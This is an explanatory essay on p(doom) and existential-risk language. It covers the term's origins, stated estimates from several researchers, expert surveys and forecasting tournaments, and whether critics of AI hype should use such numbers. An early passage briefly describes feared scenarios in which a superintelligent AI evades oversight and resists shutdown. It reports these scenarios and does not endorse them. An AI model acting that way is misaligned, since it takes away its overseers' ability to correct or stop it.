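# Should critics of AI hype use the language of existential risk and p(doom)?

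## What is p(doom), and which critics are asked for one?

P(doom) stands for the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of event A, and AI researchers use it to tell each other how worried they are. Interviewers and legislators now ask for a p(doom) too, including from people who think that companies oversell AI. The question is awkward for these critics because they may doubt that the kind of machine it concerns will ever arrive. If they give even a tiny figure, they treat that machine as a serious possibility, but if they decline, they can look as if they are dodging the question.

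The best-known occasion was on 6 December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held a forum on long-term AI risk for senators and invited experts, the eighth of nine forums on AI. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked the guests to avoid clumsy comparisons with fire or electricity. The remarks do not mention p(doom), but according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), which spoke to people in the room, Schumer began by asking all the participants for theirs. One of them called the scene "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but also would not offer a number.

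### The terms

Existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose wording, quoted in *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, covers any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In Bostrom's sense, a war that killed billions would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt, but a permanent tyranny run by machines could be, even if it killed nobody.

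People who state a p(doom) seldom say which outcome or time span they mean. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King listed readings that range from death within five to ten years to death within 80 to 200, along with conditional versions, which give the probability of doom if someone builds a sufficiently advanced machine.

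That machine is usually called superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. In many of the feared scenarios, an AI helps to build better versions of itself faster than people can understand them, and the resulting superintelligence evades oversight and resists attempts to shut it down. In another scenario, people use powerful but obedient systems to make biological or chemical weapons, and some p(doom) estimates include this risk.

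AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence. A hype critic is someone whose public work is to challenge such claims, whatever their view of long-term danger. In the KQED radio interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, two such critics, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, described how hype works. Hanna traced it to the fear of missing out. Managers hear that competitors will leave them behind, and teachers hear that they are failing to prepare their students. Bender described a technique she calls "citations to the future", in which a seller excuses a product's present faults by pointing to what a later version will do. She also objected to sentences in which a computer system appears to act by itself, because they hide the people who built or used it.

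### From a comment thread to the Senate

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for the rationalist community, which tries to reason more accurately and has long discussed threats to humanity. Tyler used the term for the probability that the world would end from any cause. Tyler was already sceptical, asking why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggesting, with the phrase "Doom sells," that some of them were after attention.

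For years p(doom) was an inside joke, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a 2023 essay named after the term, recalled a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to say your name and give your p(doom). Aryeh Englander, a graduate student writing a dissertation on how to estimate such risks properly, told Marcus that the expression was a field-wide in-joke that stood in for more careful concepts. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly attributed an estimate of 2 percent to "a rigorous Bayesian methodology". Aaronson had taken the geometric mean of the 50 percent that rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent that all other friends might, so that both camps would sneer equally. Aaronson also explained that the 2 percent covered only the classic story of a runaway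 machine, and put a much higher probability on an existential catastrophe in which AI played some causal part.

The joke reached a wider audience in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, prominent researchers began to warn of extinction, some in open letters, and reporters needed a way to summarise how alarmed each expert was. On the day of Schumer's forum, the New York Times called p(doom) "the morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley". The data journalist Amanda Shendruk later quoted that line in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and denied that p(doom) was a statistic at all. A day after the forum, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it to readers as slang, next to "rizz", and explained that "a high p(doom) means you're a doomer", so by then the number was a label for the person giving it as well as an estimate.

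Most of the public encountered the term p(doom) even later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly agreed and gave a figure for the risk. A month later the economist and columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

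### Five stated values

Lists of p(doom) values circulate widely, and most give only a percentage for each person. The table gives each person's wording. The remarks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, come from If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that promotes the case for extreme concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his remark on stage at a conference, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Hubinger's words come from the post itself, which Marcus (2026) reproduced in full in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The remark by Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award and a long-standing opponent of extinction warnings, comes from the Axios explainer.

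| Who | Date | Value | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | over 50% | "the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
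| Yann LeCun | reported September 2026 | no figure | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Only Hubinger gave a complete forecast, with an event (AI kills all humans), a probability and a deadline. Shendruk reported it as a chance of over 10 percent "by 2030", but the deadline in Hubinger's post was a decade away, in 2036. The earlier date probably comes from Coxon, who had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no probability.

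When asked for a p(doom), Amodei replied "I really hate that term" and gave a 25 percent chance that the future goes really badly and a 75 percent chance that it goes really well, which leaves no probability for anything in between. He did not mention extinction, but Shendruk's list puts him at 10 to 25 percent and defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction.

Hinton's estimate is the hardest to state as a single figure. His personal impression was that the risk was over 50 percent, but he put it at 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the views of other experts. In a 2026 BBC interview reported by Harford, he called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He told CNN that all such numbers are wild guesses. Researchers have given thousands of similar estimates in surveys.

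### The critics

Critics of AI hype, whom journalists tend to treat as one camp, share a dislike of inflated claims but disagree about whether very capable machines are possible. That disagreement affects how each of them can respond to questions about p(doom).

Bender, of the University of Washington, and Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote the book *The AI Con*, which opens with Schumer's forum. They object to products that don't do what their sellers promise and to the harm that automated systems already cause. Hanna's examples in the KQED interview included sexual deepfakes and the selection of targets in Gaza. Bender also counts "doomerism" as "another kind of AI hype", because warning that a system could kill everyone implies that it is powerful. The scholar Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads the claims it attacks.

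These two are the most sceptical of the group about capability. Bender denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies, and says that people have used the phrase since 1955 to raise money. In her account, a language model only models which bits of words go with which others. Her best-known illustration, which TIME retold in a profile, is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders, learns to predict what each will say, and then cuts in and impersonates one of them. It fails when the other islander needs help against a bear, because it never understood what the words meant. The argument is about understanding, and sets no obvious limit on what a system without understanding might do. Bender also published it in 2020, long before what Axios in September 2026 called "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and cyber capability.

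Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the institute where Hanna works, showed with Joy Buolamwini that facial analysis systems were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. She objects that the people with the least power bear the harm first. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also argued that nobody can test artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad, human-like abilities) for safety because nobody has properly defined it. That is a reason not to try to build it, rather than a prediction that the attempt will fail.

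Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who became known for debunking commercial claims about AI, object to unsupported predictions from salespeople and forecasters of extinction alike. Shendruk quotes them as saying that forecasters of existential risk from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models "that make their hunches more credible than yours". Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to transform society and keep improving, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and institutions change.

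Marcus has spent years pointing out the errors of language models. In the 2023 essay, he was "much more worried about the overapplication of mediocre AI", for instance in hiring or military strategy, than about machines clever enough to catch their own mistakes. Yet he accepts that superintelligence is possible. In September 2026 he wrote that it was not yet true that machines were superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually", and he rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

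When an interviewer asks for a p(doom), Bender can answer that the question comes from misunderstanding what the technology is. Marcus instead has to explain why a machine he thinks will probably exist one day is not the main thing to worry about.

### Three choices and four courses

"Adopting the vocabulary" of existential risk can mean three separate things. A critic may use terms such as "x-risk" and "superintelligence" as ordinary words, state a p(doom), or accept that extinction should take priority over fraud, discrimination, surveillance and the other harms that AI systems already cause.

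People regularly use the term "p(doom)", give a number, or advocate on x-risk without doing the other two. Schumer used the term in front of a room of experts but did not share a number of his own. Amodei gave a number but disowned the term. King, an x-risk advocate (someone who wants the danger of extinction treated as a leading public priority), thinks others on that side should stop saying "p(doom)" because it is ambiguous and harms their cause. Marcus put the term at the head of an essay, then wrote that uncontrollable superintelligence "may not be the most important risk" for policy.

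A critic who is asked for a p(doom) can refuse to give one, as Hanna did in telling KQED that talk of p(doom) means "asking the wrong question and focusing on the wrong things". Another option is to answer. Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, put the question to Marcus in the episode *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*. The segment "What's Your P(Doom)" runs for more than fifteen minutes, and the programme billed the debate as a contest between estimates of about 50 percent and less than 1 percent.

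A critic can also propose a different probability, as Marcus did in 2023 with p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. He judged it a lot higher than the chance of extinction. One percent is roughly ten times the share of humanity he estimated Covid had killed.

The remaining option is to dispute the number, as Shendruk did by calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". Unlike critics who refuse to answer because they think the topic isn't worth their time, critics who dispute the number engage with the topic by arguing about what the figure could be based on. A critic can take more than one option at once. Marcus proposed p(catastrophe) but also answered the original question in the same essay, putting the chance of extinction any time soon somewhere above zero and below 100 percent and saying that the prospect was not very worrying to him.

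## What does a p(doom) number measure, and can it be trusted?

The term "p(doom)" can refer to several different forecasts, and a person can hold all of them without contradiction. For example, someone who asks Maria, an invented forecaster, for her p(doom) might have any of four questions in mind.

| Question (invented example) | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2035? | 2% |
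| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 10% |
| Will AI cause extinction, or permanently disempower humanity, by 2100? | 25% |
| Will it do either of these by 2100 if someone builds superintelligence? | about 36% |

The first three answers rise because each question covers everything in the one above it and something more. The fourth answer is the probability of doom given superintelligence. Maria thinks there is a 70 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2100, and for simplicity she assumes that all the danger comes from it. She therefore divides the probability of doom by the probability of superintelligence, 0.25 / 0.70, and gets about 0.36. If a reporter asked only for "your p(doom)", Maria could truthfully answer either 2 percent or 36 percent.

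Real figures change further as people repeat them. Shendruk repeated Hubinger's forecast of more than 10 percent but gave the deadline as 2030 instead of 2036, which made it much more alarming. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over ten years would come to only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Shendruk, a data journalist, made the slip in an article about how little such numbers mean, a few sentences after quoting the original wording.

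### The case against the numbers, step by step

Maria can remove the ambiguity by naming an event and a date, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to using even a clearly defined estimate of AI existential risk to justify laws. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept x-risk forecasting as an academic exercise and agree that one can in principle put a probability on a one-off event. But they point out that if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. A forecaster could offer past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

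Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those similar drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is. Choosing the class always involves some judgement. This matters little for car accidents, where a different choice might change the estimate by 20 percent, but the right class is less clear for political events. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

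Even a good reference class may not support an estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the death of everyone on Earth gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. But titotal advised readers not to take this very seriously, because a slight bend in the curve beyond the data would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

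Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that some of the most serious risks have no clear reference class and that governments have to think about them anyway. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet officials still need to judge whether a given move in Ukraine would make their use more likely. Hickman also said that Metaculus users put the probability of a Russian invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, thirteen days before the attack, while respected news outlets were still publishing articles saying it would not happen.

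This shows that a crowd can usefully track an unusual event as it approaches, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny. It doesn't show much about forecasts of AI risk, because states have invaded their neighbours many times and the Metaculus users learned within three months whether they were right.

Forecasters can sometimes use a theory to estimate a risk that has no past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when a machine will match the computing power of a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this depends on much shakier assumptions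 and doesn't address whether humans would lose control of AI.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides the estimate into parts. It lists four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years: the science might stall, people might ban the research, the machines might have goals that leave us alive, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure rates, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard had a 50 percent chance of holding, the probability of doom would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent, it would be 0.16 percent. Dividing the estimate this way makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but somebody still has to guess the inputs, and fairly modest changes to them can change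 the answer almost fortyfold.

A reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology first estimated p(doom) at about 1 in 10,000, then multiplied five conditional guesses together and got 1 percent, a hundred times as much. The reader then adjusted the result back down, partly because the idea seemed to them like the thinking of a doomsday cult. Someone with the opposite instinct could just as easily have adjusted it up.

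The remaining possible reason to trust a p(doom) number is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings or AI risk. They add that the usual scores barely penalize exaggerating the probability of rare events. To show this, they compare an imaginary forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It would take around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

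Telling F from G takes so many forecasts because they disagree on only about one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the average gap between their logarithmic scores is on the order of ε². Detecting a gap that small amid the chance variation in the scores takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. This assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the chance variation would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. The best-known forecasting tournament on existential risk had 172 questions, which is too few in either case.

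Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that p(doom) estimates tend to be too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. They set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

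Finally, they make a political argument that a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, especially when a few people bear most of the burden, as developers would under a ban on releasing AI models openly. An expert's unexplained estimate of 10 percent is not such a reason. Campaigners do use these estimates to argue for government limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build superintelligence, cites Bengio's 20 percent, Amodei's 10 to 25 percent and a survey of researchers as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that the threat is significant.

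Aryeh Englander, the graduate student who had told Marcus that p(doom) was an in-joke, accepted much of this in a comment at AI as Normal Technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also advised governments against restricting AI development and said that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They wanted policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also have to help if it turned out to be high. Hickman similarly complained that "likely to increase" is itself a forecast, but without a number anyone could check.

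Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend that claim in a later essay, so Englander had not caught them in a contradiction. But the reply does limit how critics of AI hype can use their argument. A critic who rejects a 10 percent estimate as baseless can't then offer 0.01 percent as the sober alternative, because by the same argument that figure has no basis either.

### What AI researchers have answered

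Journalists and campaigners often cite surveys instead of individuals, in the hope that thousands of guesses are more reliable than one. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied, some only in part. The group asked some respondents how likely they thought it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5 percent.

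The survey asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. The answer should be lower, since people could also destroy themselves with AI they did control, but the median was higher, at 10 percent. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each version, or that a more specific story might feel more likely.

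The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, makes chance a less plausible explanation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited around 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778, or 15 percent, took part. Several times as many people answered each question as before, and the narrower question still produced the higher figure. The table shows the answers to both questions, to a version with a deadline, and to a more general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

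| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome from human inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, assuming that such machines exist | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

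Reports of these figures sometimes leave out part of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4 percent as "extinction risk within 100 years", but the question also covered humanity surviving but losing all power. That figure comes from the 655 people whose version of the question included a deadline. Scientific American found the same omission in headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the surveys can't separate the two outcomes, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. The choice between mean and median matters too. At least half of the 655 answered 5 percent or less, and a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to almost three times that.

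Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming headline. He also objected that the survey focused on how much people should worry instead of on careful analysis of particular risks, and he doubted that many respondents had done such an analysis. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it because the questions didn't include any explanation of how AI was supposed to kill everyone.

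Dietterich's complaint describes the assumption accurately, but the assumption doesn't explain the high numbers. The only question that included it had the lowest mean of the four, and it was absent from the questions that named extinction and disempowerment. His other objection is harder to answer, since nobody had to give a reason for their percentage.

Critics have also asked whether worried people were more likely to reply. Grace answers this well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, and people who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. So enthusiasts for the topic did not create that figure. It is harder to measure the effect of people who, like Dietterich, look at the questions and leave. Margaret Mitchell,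 chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also pointed out that AI Impacts had not drawn on the main AI ethics conferences. Many researchers who study present harms publish there, so the best-known survey of expert opinion probably under-represents the people most likely to object to it.

The wording of a question affected other answers even more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The aggregate forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers don't know why the answers to such similar questions were 69 years apart, and they concede that effects like this are a reason not to treat any of the averages as accurate. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in mid-2026 the AI Impacts website still listed its results as "coming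 soon".

It also matters who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The organisers had changed the wording a little, and more than two years had passed since the AI Impacts survey, but they thought much of the difference between the two results came from the kind of person who goes to such an event.

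Surveys can also ask about risk without asking for probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports no p(doom) figures, despite its title. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. About 10 percent (111 people) replied. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable and quite close to Marcus's position, but a p(doom) figure can't show that someone holds both.

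Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak (−0.23 between knowing one central concept and thinking the risks overstated) and could equally exist because people who are already worried read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field had also attended.

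### The forecasting tournament

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had to do much more. From June to October they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with money as an incentive. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting things such as elections and wars, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organisers later reviewed the accuracy of the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

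Participants changed very few minds. The median AI expert finished with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 percent. The experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter at 12 percent or above and another quarter at 0.25 percent or below. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind, read the written reasons and found the same speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might come up with in casual conversation.

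The organisers also tested how much the answers depend on the form of the question. As titotal recounts, they first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. Because the organisers changed the format and added examples at the same time, nobody can tell which had the greater effect. The result shows that most of these people had no settled number in mind before they were asked, but not that the lower figure is better.

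AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would change their answers so much. Only one study has found an effect of this size. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI had probably come across comparisons with other rare disasters, yet they gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that respondents meant what they said, but it doesn't show whether they had grounds for their estimates.

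By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute could score the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. One of the four was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025 and which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

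Critics of AI hype often prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if one had to trust either group, it should be the forecasters. That advice now looks doubtful for AI. Still, an AI that can win a mathematics medal is not necessarily lethal, and the institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and high or low estimates of existential risk. As Narayanan and Kapoor expected, there is not yet a track record that could settle which group to believe.

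### Objections from people who fear AI

Some of the sharpest objections to p(doom) come from people who think the danger is real and large. Isaac King, who listed the term's many possible meanings, also thinks it fails to persuade. Most people don't talk in explicit probabilities, and when they hear an odd-sounding number attached to an odd-sounding claim, they tend to reject both. King adds that x-risk advocates have come to use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group, which Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, also noticed. King advises telling the public that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology" and giving percentages only to listeners who are used to them, while stating exactly what event the percentage refers to.

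Another LessWrong contributor, who hates the term just as much, objects that averaging p(doom) estimates can count some opinions twice. Suppose people are guessing how many beans are in a jar, and someone writes down 1,000. The next person, an expert, privately thinks 5,000 but sees the 1,000 and compromises on 3,000. The compromise may well be wise, but anyone who then averages the written guesses counts the first one twice. Similarly, Hinton reached the lower of his two p(doom) figures by allowing for what other experts think, so a list that includes it alongside those experts' own estimates counts their views twice. Few lists show which kind of estimate they contain.

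The same writer complains that p(doom) treats the future as something to watch, like a football match, when the people talking about it can affect the result. A husband who tells his wife they have an 8 percent chance of divorcing within five years may raise that chance by saying so. This problem also makes low numbers misleading, because a listener can't distinguish people who assume that humanity will see the danger coming and slow down from people who see no need to slow down.

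It is difficult to fix this by asking for the risk if nobody does anything about it, because AI has no natural "do nothing" case, as a commenter at AI as Normal Technology explained. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so scientists can calculate the danger first and the benefit of deflecting them afterwards. AI poses no danger unless somebody builds it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions.

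Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his programme for their p(doom), replied to the LessWrong writer. He conceded that if everyone's answer fell between 10 and 90 percent, arguing over whether 30 or 70 was better would be a waste of a debate. But he said that more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and that he learns from the answer which kind of conversation he is in. He gave the example of a debate in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about regulation. He thought their positions became much easier to follow once Tegmark had said over 90 percent and Ball under 0.1 percent. He estimated that the question provides about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, but he considered that bit very important.

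This is a good defence of p(doom) as an opening question, but a weaker defence of the question's neutrality, because Shapira also calls answers such as 0.1 percent crazy. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent is much closer to 0.1 percent than to Shapira's 10 percent threshold. A critic who gives a very low number on Shapira's programme can expect to spend the rest of the conversation explaining why it is so low.

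### What a listener can take from a number

A stated p(doom) is mainly evidence about the person who states it, but that evidence can be useful. AI Impacts notes that before the surveys, people often assumed nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Thousands of replies show that this was wrong, even if they are poor forecasts.

Even the speaker's attitude is easy to misread from a p(doom) figure. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times smaller. Khan evidently considered 15 percent low, though few people would board a plane that had a 15 percent chance of crashing.

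A p(doom) number also leaves out the reasons behind it. One person might say 1 percent because superintelligence seems very unlikely, another because it seems likely but easy to control, and a third because they are sure governments will ban it in time. The first person has no reason to support safety laws aimed at superintelligence, but the third person's estimate depends on such laws.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such reasons in interviews from a popular technology podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but seldom about present facts. The guests included Yann LeCun, whose estimate Field gives as effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate Field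 gives as 99 percent. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it, while Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure could be final and that no software stays free of faults for ever. Deciding which of them to believe therefore depends on how quickly AI will improve and whether people would get a second chance after a failure.

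## Does using the vocabulary help to sell AI?

Some critics would refuse to give a p(doom) even if forecasters could calculate one reliably. They think talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, and that anything that makes AI sound powerful helps companies sell it. This is the criti-hype that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, described in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the seller's claim that the technology will change everything, but says the change will be bad rather than good.

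Vinsel was writing before ChatGPT, and one of his targets was criticism of social media. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, former employees of the big platforms warned that the platforms' products could steer what billions of users thought and did. The platforms were telling advertisers much the same thing, so someone could finish the film frightened of Facebook and also convinced that its adverts work. Vinsel later applied the idea to AI as a guest on the Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

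In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna make a similar case against both "Boosters", who promise that AI will cure cancer, and "Doomers", who warn that it will kill everyone. In their view, both groups expect a machine with extraordinary powers and leave its makers in charge of the outcome. Russell Johnson quotes their line "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster" in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. They accept that some signatories of public warnings were genuinely concerned, but they say others, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were using the supposed danger to show off the power of AI and attract investment.

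Bender called such talk "a sales technique" in an interview for Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*. The science writer John Horgan, who heard Bender speak in April 2026, goes further in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026). He compares the industry to a protection racket, whose bosses offer to keep people safe from a threat they created.

Bender and Hanna also write that nearly all "Doomers" consider AI development a net good. That is a fair description of Amodei, who puts the chance of a very good future at 75 percent. It is much less accurate for the researchers who have resigned over the danger, or the campaigners who want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. They agree with the companies that superintelligence is possible, but reach the opposite conclusion about whether to build it.

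The British writer Richard Seymour restated the argument after Coxon's resignation, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He asks why anyone would keep building a machine that they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody. He answers that the danger itself serves as the justification: if conscientious people don't build the machine, somebody worse will build it carelessly. On this account, a frightening estimate of the risk is also a reason to give the careful company more money.

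### What the question takes for granted

If somebody asks "When did you stop smoking?", any direct answer, such as "last year", accepts that you used to smoke. To avoid accepting that, you have to correct the question ("I never smoked"), which can sound evasive when the question is more complicated. Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a presupposition. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), the linguist Bender rejects several of the industry's assumptions, including that "AI" is a thing and that it is inevitable.

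"What is your p(doom)?" takes the following for granted:

- The person has such a probability. "Your p(doom)" assumes that one exists, just as "your car" assumes that you have a car.
- "Doom" is one definite event, which both people understand in the same way.
- "AI" is one definite thing that could cause it, rather than a loose label for many products from many companies.
- The answer is worth having. This is a suggestion rather than a strict presupposition, but interviewers rarely ask about things they consider trivial.

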